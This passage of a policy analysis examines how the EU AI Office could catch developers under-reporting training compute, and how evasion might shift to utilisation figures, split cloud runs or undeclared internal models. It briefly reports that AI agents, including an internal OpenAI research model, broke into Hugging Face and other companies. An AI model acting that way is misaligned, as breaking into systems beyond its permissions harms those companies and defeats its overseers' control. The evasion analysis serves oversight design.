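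If the letters went mainly to companies that the AI Office hardly knew, they may have reached the mid-sized developers with the most to gain from under-reporting. The Office could then ask each developer for a breakdown of its compute.

### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the developer's answers are insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks. But the developer of an undeclared model would dispute that classification, so the Office would probably have to send questions first.

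*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as any other access that the developer's employees have. The regulation does not mention training logs, but its list is open-ended and Article 91 should cover them anyway.

With the parameters, officials could count P in the 6·P·D formula exactly. They would still need the developer's records for D, the number of training tokens, because there seems to be no reliable way to work it out from a finished model. The source code might help if it includes the settings of the training run. The hosting infrastructure would probably reveal little, because the machines that run the model for users may not be the ones that trained it.

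An evaluation is better at showing what a model can do. The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests, which makes it harder to adjust the model to them. It can also appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but shrinks the pool of qualified evaluators, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) already describes as small.

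The AI Office also has new powers to inspect companies' premises, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These powers seem to apply to its supervision of AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models behind them. The related penalties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* apply only to companies covered by Article 75(1). These include companies that build a system on their own model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Inspectors might therefore be able to visit a developer that sells its own chatbot, but it is unclear whether they could demand training records for the underlying model.

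### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

Outside experts can also bring a model to the AI Office's attention. The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect, even without proof, that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk classification, according to the Commission's *Article 90*. The panel may use its own information, and it can also ask the Commission to request information from the developer.

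An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). At least 31 of the 60 members would therefore have to agree, perhaps using only public information. They might support an alert about a model that matches the leading ones, but probably not about an ordinary model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, but it is poorly suited to reporting a false compute figure. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so a company would have to complain about something related, such as missing risk assessments. It would also have little evidence, because Annex XII of the Act entitles it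 to learn the model's number of parameters but not its training compute.

A company that complains would also have to give its name. PPC Land points out that the developer can read the complaint when it exercises its rights of defence, and that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it. A company that depends on a model may not want to accuse its supplier over a few percent of compute. A company that has modified the model has more reason to complain, since its own duties may depend on the original developer's figure.

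Whistleblowers can report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which has a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds suppliers to the list. An engineer at a cloud provider could therefore report how much compute a customer's training run used, even though the provider has no duty to report it.

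An insider can also give the Commission the kind of internal message it would need to prove that an estimate within the 30% margin was made in bad faith. But the engineer who knows that the run used 18 trillion tokens may never see the document in which the company reported 15 trillion. And according to AIWI, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had no protection against retaliation until August 2026. Employees in the United States may still doubt that European law would help them against an American employer.

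### Estimating compute from outside

Outside researchers can estimate training compute from a model's size, data, hardware or performance. But if they take the parameter and token counts from the developer's own publications, any false count will make their estimate wrong too. To detect a false figure, they need at least one number that the developer does not control.

Anyone checking a developer's figure can count the parameters of an open-weight model. For a closed model, they may have to infer the size from its speed and price, and guess the amount of data from what similar developers use. Estimates based on hardware use also depend on the assumed utilisation. When the Commission estimated one model's compute from its published chip-hours, it assumed a utilisation of 50%. At 35%, the result would have been 30% lower, so this assumption alone could produce an error as large as the margin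 allowed to developers.

If a developer records 9.8×10^24 FLOP, the 30% margin allows a true value of up to 1.27×10^25. An outside estimate contradicts the report only if it exceeds that level by more than its own margin of error.

| What the outsider knows | Possible error | Lowest estimate that contradicts the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable figures for parameters, data and hardware | Factor of 1.4 | 1.8×10^25 |
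| The parameters, and the data to within a factor of two | Factor of 2 | 2.5×10^25 |
| The parameters to within a factor of three, and the data to within a factor of two | Factor of about 3.7 | 4.7×10^25 |

The first row uses the average difference that Erben and colleagues found between the two estimation methods, so some errors would be larger. The other rows are illustrative, and the last assumes that the two errors are independent. With a factor-of-two error, the true value could be half the estimate or double it, a much wider range than the developer's 30%.

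Outside estimates could expose a developer that hid about half of its compute or more. They would be almost useless for catching the example developer if it recorded 9.8×10^24 instead of 1.13×10^25, because the reduction is only 13% and many of the estimates also leave out synthetic data.

### What a model's performance can reveal

Customers and officials can test a model even if its developer keeps the training logs secret. If the model performs as well as models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office has a reason to ask how the developer trained it, whatever figure the developer has recorded. The Office may not need the compute figure, because the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating the model as systemic-risk.

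Estimating a model's training compute from its performance can make an honest figure look false, because some developers get the same performance from less compute. For example, an official who judged DeepSeek-V3 by its performance might have estimated that it took as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, more than 11 times what DeepSeek's published numbers imply. Distillation and better data can cause the same error.

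Most developers whose models look suspicious may be honest. Suppose 20 developers record training compute totals just below 10^25 FLOP, and two of the totals are false. The two models with false totals perform like models above the threshold, but so do six others that their developers trained efficiently. If the AI Office investigates all eight, three-quarters of its investigations will involve honest developers.

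The Office could narrow this down by asking each developer to explain its result. A developer with an efficient method should be able to describe it and show experiments in which it saved compute. A developer that had left part of the training run out of its reported total would have to invent the method and the records of developing it.

The Commission might instead designate a capable model without ever determining how much compute its training used. A developer that had lied would then lose most of what it gained by lying. But it would avoid the fine for its false figure, and its duties would start at designation instead of being backdated.

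### Staff, pace and priorities

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, when Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question before enforcement began. Stan gives a slightly lower count of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for assessing attacks and model theft, but auditing a training run also requires people who know how large training runs work.

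Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the current safety unit. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But these are among the most advanced models and can be classified without a precise compute figure.

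Critics also want the Office to act faster. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of an incident at OpenAI from a company blog post. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. This approach may work well with a developer that made an honest mistake, but a developer that has hidden its model is unlikely to take part in such discussions.

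*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three campaign groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement of the AI Act. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare, and said the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

The Commission's most prominent cases concern AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other companies. It may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both developers how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the developers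 had changed in response. Neither developer is publicly known to be under suspicion over its compute figures. The investigations would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but they would also occupy staff who could otherwise check smaller developers.

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach or, if the breach is continuing, up to five years after it ends. Each formal request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. If failing to notify counts as a continuing breach until the model is withdrawn, a developer that sells an undeclared model for two years and then withdraws it could be fined at any time in the seven years after sales begin.

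Suppose that each year the AI Office asks one in ten such developers for raw training records, and that half of these checks lead to a fine. The chance of punishment is then 5% a year, or about 30% over seven years. That is above the 25% at which silence stopped being cheaper than compliance for the example developer. But officials may have little interest in a model that nobody uses. If they check only during the two years it is on sale, the chance is about 10% and silence is cheaper. For a slanted estimate, if only one check in ten led to a fine, the chance would be about 7% even over seven years.

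### Models that stay inside the company

A model that a developer uses only internally is much harder to find, because it has no customers and the developer may publish no test results. The AI Office would probably have to rely on whistleblowers or on the developer's own answers.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the developer must notify the Commission of such a model. The AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market (amended text, Osborne Clarke). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*). A developer could argue that a model it never sells is permanently excluded.

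Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they never sell. The wording gives some support for an exemption, because "before they are placed on the market" is an odd way to describe models that will never be sold. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might therefore not qualify.

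The dispute became more urgent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. The public learned about that model's role because of the break-in, and a developer whose internal model causes no such incident may never have to mention the model.

An internal model can also help a developer keep a released model below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5×10^25 FLOP, uses it only in-house and distils a smaller model from it. The smaller model's training compute is 9.0×10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to run the parent during distillation. The Commission's counting rules let the developer leave out the compute used to train the parent. If the Act doesn't cover the parent, the developer has no compute-based duty to notify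 the Commission about either model. The smaller model might still perform well enough for the AI Office to ask how the developer trained it, and an honest answer would reveal the parent.

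## Whether cloud-provider records would change what developers report

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills record how many chips it rented and for how many hours. A regulator could compare those bills with the developer's compute figure, so it would not have to rely on the developer for the number of chips or the running time. Utilisation would be the only part of the hardware formula that still came from the developer alone.

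### Proposals to use cloud records

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed giving cloud providers in the United States duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Providers would find out who owns any customer that buys a very large amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. One of the main aims was to stop foreign militaries from using American chips remotely. But Egan and Heim also pointed out that cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total FLOP without seeing its code or data.

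In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues extended the idea to checking what developers report about themselves. They call the calculation "compute accounting". The cloud provider can apply the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation or, for more precision, use measurements such as chip activity, network traffic and power consumption. Six cloud providers told the researchers that companies like theirs often already collect such data to improve their services.

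Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turned this into a procedure for enforcing American export controls. Twice a year, cloud providers would report each customer's total FLOP, along with billing records, to the government or an accredited auditor. They rate the method as moderately effective because a sophisticated customer could evade it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that both AI companies and cloud providers confidentially declare how they use large clusters, and that these declarations then be verified.

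No government is publicly known to compare developers' figures with cloud records in this way. Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers, but Trump revoked the order. A newer American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. This gives cloud providers a reason to find out who their customers' parent companies are and how much compute those customers use. However, the rule is an export control and does not address whether a developer's figure is correct.

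In the EU, the Commission can't question the cloud provider directly, but it could ask the developer for the provider's invoices. A developer that altered an invoice could be caught if anyone at the cloud provider saw the altered version.

### What a rental record shows

Suppose the example developer rented 5,000 H100 chips for 60 days and used them for all the work it must count. Sixty days is 5.184×10^6 seconds, so the most the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak speed is

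5,000 × 5.184×10^6 × 9.89×10^14 ≈ 2.56×10^25 FLOP

Dividing a reported total by this ceiling gives the utilisation that the report implies.

| Reported training compute | Implied utilisation | How it would look to an official |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7×10^24 | 30% | Low but possible |
| 9.8×10^24 | 38% | Ordinary |
| 1.13×10^25 (the true total) | 44% | Ordinary |
| 3×10^25 | 117% | Impossible at 16-bit speed |

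An official can use the record to spot the exaggerated figure immediately, but not to choose between 38% and 44%. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in one example, and the Commission assumed 50% in one of its own. For this rental, those assumptions give 8.7×10^24 and 1.28×10^25 FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

Even the exaggerated figure might have an innocent explanation. At the chips' 8-bit speed, the ceiling would be 5.13×10^25. A total of 3×10^25 would then imply 58% utilisation, which is high but not impossible. A bill for chip-hours doesn't show which number format the customer used, so the regulator would have to ask.

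A regulator's copy of the record also does little to protect investors, who would have to ask the developer for its invoices before buying shares. A large investor can do that, but someone who reads the developer's compute claim in a press release can't.

Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, a cloud provider that cannot measure utilisation may use a default value. The choice of default could determine whether the reported compute of a developer near the threshold exceeds it. For this rental, the provider would report 1.03×10^25 FLOP with a default of 40% and 9.0×10^24 with 35%. Neither figure would reflect how efficiently the developer used the chips. If the law treated the provider's number as correct, efficient developers would gain from a low default, and inefficient ones would have to comply with duties meant for larger training runs.

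The ceiling is also much less useful when a rental covers more than one project. If the developer kept the same 5,000 chips for a year, the chips could perform up to 1.56×10^26 FLOP, more than 15 times the threshold, so the record would be compatible with almost any claim about a single model's training compute.

### The effect on the gain from a false figure

In the earlier deterrence inequality, the cross-check changes p, the chance that the Commission detects and punishes a false figure. How much p changes depends on the size of the lie.

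Under the earlier assumptions about compliance costs and fines, under-reporting saves a developer money if the probability of detection, p, is below 25%. Suppose p is 10% without cloud records. Suppose also that, with them, the AI Office questions every developer whose implied utilisation is below 30% and catches half of the under-reporters it would otherwise have missed.

A developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP at 44% utilisation must have rented chips capable of at most about 4.5×10^25 FLOP. If it reported 9.8×10^24, its implied utilisation would be 22%, and the AI Office would ask why. Its p would rise from 10% to 55%, so it would no longer gain from lying. The example developer's implied utilisation would be 38%, so its p would stay at 10% and it would still gain from a false figure.

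Developers that use their chips most efficiently would have the most room to under-report. A developer with a true utilisation of 44% can hide about a third of its compute before the utilisation implied by its report falls below 30%, so it could get under the threshold unnoticed from a true total of up to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. At a true utilisation of 35%, the limit would be only about 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

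The cross-check could also deter some smaller lies by requiring developers to give more detail. At present the example developer can record 9.8×10^24 FLOP and say no more until someone asks. If it had to reconcile that total with its rental, it would have to state in writing that it achieved 38% utilization. Its engineers watch training speed closely because slow training wastes money, so its logs would probably show 44%. That mismatch would make it much harder to describe the low total as an honest estimate within the 30% margin. The developer might still take the risk if it expected nobody to read the logs.

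### How taxpayers responded to outside records

Tax authorities have long compared what people report with what others report about them. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

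The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to correct.

This is encouraging for the parts of a compute figure that a cloud provider records. Few developers would lie about the number of chips they rented if the regulator already had the bill. But an employer reports the taxable amount itself to the tax authority, while a cloud bill shows only chip-hours. In this respect a developer is more like a self-employed Danish taxpayer than an employee, because it still supplies the utilisation figure and decides which work counts.

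Corporate tax in Ecuador is an example of outside records covering only part of a calculation. Companies there pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. The tax authority could estimate a company's revenue from its customers' purchase records, card sales and customs data, but had much less complete information on costs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that reported revenue was below the outside estimate in 24% of company tax returns.

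In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct earlier returns. Only 10–20% of the companies did so. Among those told the exact discrepancy, companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy. But across all the companies that made corrections, reported costs rose by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so the authority collected little extra tax. The most common change was to a line called "Other Administrative Costs".

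The notices concerned years that were already over, so companies could change only what they reported. Some of the added costs may have been real, because companies sometimes leave out both revenue and costs to look smaller. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes explain the pattern, partly because the discrepancies were large and 28% of the companies had originally reported no revenue.

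Ecuador's authority had trouble punishing companies that ignored it, while the Commission can impose large fines. The threat of fines should make AI developers more likely to answer, but it would do less to stop them from changing a number that the Commission can't check.

In the first round of notices, unlike in later rounds, the authority told companies that there was a discrepancy but not how large it was, and they corrected only 36 cents per dollar. The rounds covered different companies and years, so the comparison isn't an experiment, but it suggests that many companies admitted only as much as they thought necessary. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer for its chip-hours before revealing what the cloud provider had reported. An honest developer would give roughly the same number as the provider, while a dishonest one might make a second false statement that would be easy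 to disprove.

### Where the misstatement could move

An AI developer could respond to a cross-check as the Ecuadorian companies did. Suppose the example developer first reports using 4,340 chips for 60 days at 44% utilisation, which gives 9.8×10^24 FLOP. The cloud provider's record shows 5,000 chips. The developer then corrects the number of chips but lowers its reported utilisation to 38%, which keeps the total at 9.8×10^24 FLOP.

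If the regulator could measure utilisation too, the developer could change the split it reports between training and experiments. If the developer attributed eight of the 60 days to failed experiments, which don't count, the remaining 52 days at 44% utilisation would again give 9.8×10^24 FLOP. This would be believable because most developers run experiments between stages of training.

Cloud providers could help test it. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while experiments tend to be smaller and more varied. Heim and colleagues describe software that uses these patterns to classify work, and report that one system identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. They warn that it may do worse outside the laboratory, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if errors lead to reports to a regulator. The eight days in the example would be even harder to classify, because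 a failed attempt at a large training run looks like a successful one until someone abandons it.

Private synthetic data raises a different problem, since the developer may have generated it somewhere else. At an assumed utilisation of 20%, generating the example developer's data would have taken about 2.1 million H100-hours, or 5,000 chips running for more than two weeks. If the developer rented those chips from a second cloud provider, the first provider's record would be consistent with the false total. If it bought the data from a company that runs its own model, it might have no bill for chip-hours.

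A regulator with records from both cloud providers would at least see the 2.1 million hours and could ask what they were for. The developer might say the hours went to answering customers' questions, which uses chips in much the same way as generating data. The regulator could test that answer by comparing the hours with the number of customers. A company that had not yet released a product would find the hours hard to explain.

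A developer could also hide a whole training run by splitting it between cloud providers. If it trained for 30 days with one and 30 with another, each would see only half of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that one cloud provider's records don't show a customer's use of other providers or of its own chips. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers divided their money into smaller amounts, and Congress eventually acted against this.

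Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a developer that moves a run between providers still needs thousands of chips at a time. Providers could also share information with each other, although Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict this. A simpler option would be for each provider to report to the regulator, which could add up the totals. That would still miss a developer that used a foreign provider with no duty to report, or rented chips through a company with a different name.

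### Developers that own their chips

A developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud bill for a regulator to check. Its accounts may show how many chips it bought, but not how it used them. In a year, 20,000 H100s could perform up to 6.2×10^26 FLOP, 62 times the EU threshold. To check a claim about one model's training compute, a regulator would need to know how all the chips were used.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer list every piece of work in its data centres, prove that none of it belonged to a training run above the threshold, and show that the listed work adds up to the centres' capacity. This would make it harder to leave out a run, because the missing chip-hours would show up as a gap. But the developer could fill the gap with invented experiments unless someone could verify each entry.

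Chips could provide some of that verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that produce digitally signed records of how much work they have done, which could support reporting under laws such as the AI Act. These records would be much harder for a developer to alter than a spreadsheet. Only chips with this feature would produce them, so a regulator would need another method for older chips.

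Electricity bills are a weaker substitute. A large training run uses a lot of power for weeks, but so do climate simulations and other scientific computing. Heim and colleagues add that power consumption doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. A bill could show that a data centre was busy, but not whether a model's training compute was above or below 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips, though they could also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included dummy servers with copied serial numbers, meant to convince inspectors that the real ones had not left. A developer trying to hide training would instead have to conceal chips that were there, which is probably harder in a large building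 with a large power supply.

Although outside records are lacking for privately owned chips, a cross-check against cloud providers' records would still reach many of the developers that have the most to gain from under-reporting. The largest AI companies are the most likely to own their data centres, but they have little to gain from understating the compute used to train their flagship models. Mid-sized companies have more to gain and are more likely to rent. However, some of them might respond to a cross-check by buying chips, partly to avoid leaving a record, and large companies' smaller models would remain difficult to check.

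### Cloud providers with a stake in the developer

Cross-checking a developer's report against cloud records relies on the cloud provider telling the truth, but providers often depend on a few large AI companies for revenue, and some have invested in them. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and noted that Google builds data centres for its own models. They warned that such arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both sides gain if the developer moves quickly.

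A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such incentives can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, often less than proper measurements would have cost. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

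Under the new system, the regulator assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very clean ones. The new system made false passes 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. Factories under the new system, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution.

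Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

A cloud provider has one advantage over those auditors because it measures chip-hours for billing, long before a regulator asks about them. If it gave the regulator a lower number, the discrepancy would show in its invoices and perhaps in its tax records. The temptation to please the customer is a greater risk where the provider has to use judgement, for example in estimating utilisation or deciding whether certain work was an experiment. To help a developer stay below the threshold, it could report utilisation of 38% instead of 44% without falsifying a bill.

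Bills are also less reliable between close partners. An investor may supply computing in exchange for shares or at a large discount, so the amount paid is a poor guide to the number of chips used. A regulator should therefore ask for chip-hours. If the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, there may be no invoice, and the regulator must again rely on the developer's own report. Heim and colleagues would subject such companies to extra outside scrutiny, and suggest rules to keep cloud providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

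Some cloud providers compete with their customers, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. These providers have less reason to hide a customer's compute than providers that have invested in the customer. But customers have good reason to object if a law makes a competitor collect detailed data about their training.

### What would make the check more reliable

Measured utilisation would make the biggest difference for a developer near the threshold. If the cloud provider's logs showed that the example developer had achieved between 42% and 46% of peak speed, its compute would be between 1.08×10^25 and 1.18×10^25 FLOP, and a report of 9.8×10^24 would be below that range. According to Heim and colleagues, some cloud providers already collect data on chip activity, but a regulator could use the data only if the provider had kept them. A rule could require providers to keep the data for five years, the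 basic period in which the Commission can impose a fine.

The logs would need a standard definition of utilisation. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip is busy, but a chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing only 44% of the operations it could. An official who used the first figure in place of the second would more than double the estimate of training compute.

A measured total may also include work that developers need not count, such as recomputing intermediate results. Recomputing all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so a developer that honestly reports 9.0×10^24 FLOP could have performed 1.2×10^25 operations. A regulator that compared the two numbers without adjusting for this would wrongly accuse the developer of hiding a quarter of its compute.

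Random audits could catch smaller lies that don't look suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses repeating part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the run took place as described. An auditor could use the same method to measure the average number of operations per step over a few hundred training steps, then multiply by the number of steps in the logs. This would take little computation, but the auditor would need access to the model and some of its data.

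With a break-even chance of 25%, the number of audits needed depends on how often auditing a false figure leads to a fine. If it did so 90% of the time, the regulator would have to audit about 28% of developers to make lying unprofitable. If it did so only half the time, the regulator would have to audit half of them. For a group of 40 developers near the threshold, that means about 11 audits in the first case and 20 in the second. The audits would have to include developers just below 10^25 FLOP, who currently file nothing, so the regulator would first need the cloud records to find them.

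Gujarat's results suggest that the regulator should choose the auditors. At €100,000 per audit, 11 audits would cost €1.1 million. The regulator could cover this by charging each of the 40 developers €27,500, so that no developer pays its own auditor. It could also have a second team repeat some audits and base part of the auditors' pay on the results. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited outside auditors for American export controls, though no accreditation scheme existed when they wrote.

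Cloud providers would need a reason to cooperate as well. Egan and Heim write that American regulators didn't enforce reporting duties on banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. A duty to report chip-hours might have as little effect if cloud providers faced no penalty for ignoring it.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

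The objection that collecting cloud-provider records could expose trade secrets is more serious than the privacy objection. Detailed logs could reveal how a developer divided the work among its chips and roughly how much data it used. A central collection of these logs would be an attractive target for spies and competitors. The privacy objection is weaker because chip-hours reveal little about individuals, and European privacy law mainly protects people rather than companies.

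Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could keep the records themselves and contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect most customers' secrets, but a utilisation of 38% wouldn't be suspicious, so the example developer's false figure would stay hidden. Security features built into some chips might eventually let a developer prove its total compute without revealing anything else, but researchers have done less work on measuring training compute this way than on other kinds of audit.

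Governments might also misuse the records. An American cloud provider that reported to the Commission would be telling a foreign government about its customers, and a European developer might worry that American authorities could obtain the same data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with its partners. This would require agreements between governments, and courts have twice struck down data-sharing arrangements between the EU and the United States.

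The cost of checking customers should be modest if the rules cover only very large ones. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $14 million at $2 an hour, and few customers spend that much on one project. Banks' experience is still a reason for caution. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, although these institutions have far more customers. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP and chips become cheaper, cloud providers will have to check more customers every year.

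Checking reports against cloud records would also burden some honest developers. An inexperienced new company might achieve only 28% utilisation on the example developer's 5,000 chips. Its true total of 7.2×10^24 FLOP would look suspiciously low, and it would have to spend time proving that its utilisation was that poor. The regulator could reduce this burden by first asking for a week of training logs, which an honest company should be able to produce quickly.

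Some developers might move their training to countries where cloud providers don't report, but the AI Act would still apply if they offered their models in the EU. The Commission could ask such a developer to obtain an equivalent record from its cloud provider. If the developer refused, the Commission could examine the developer's own logs more closely.
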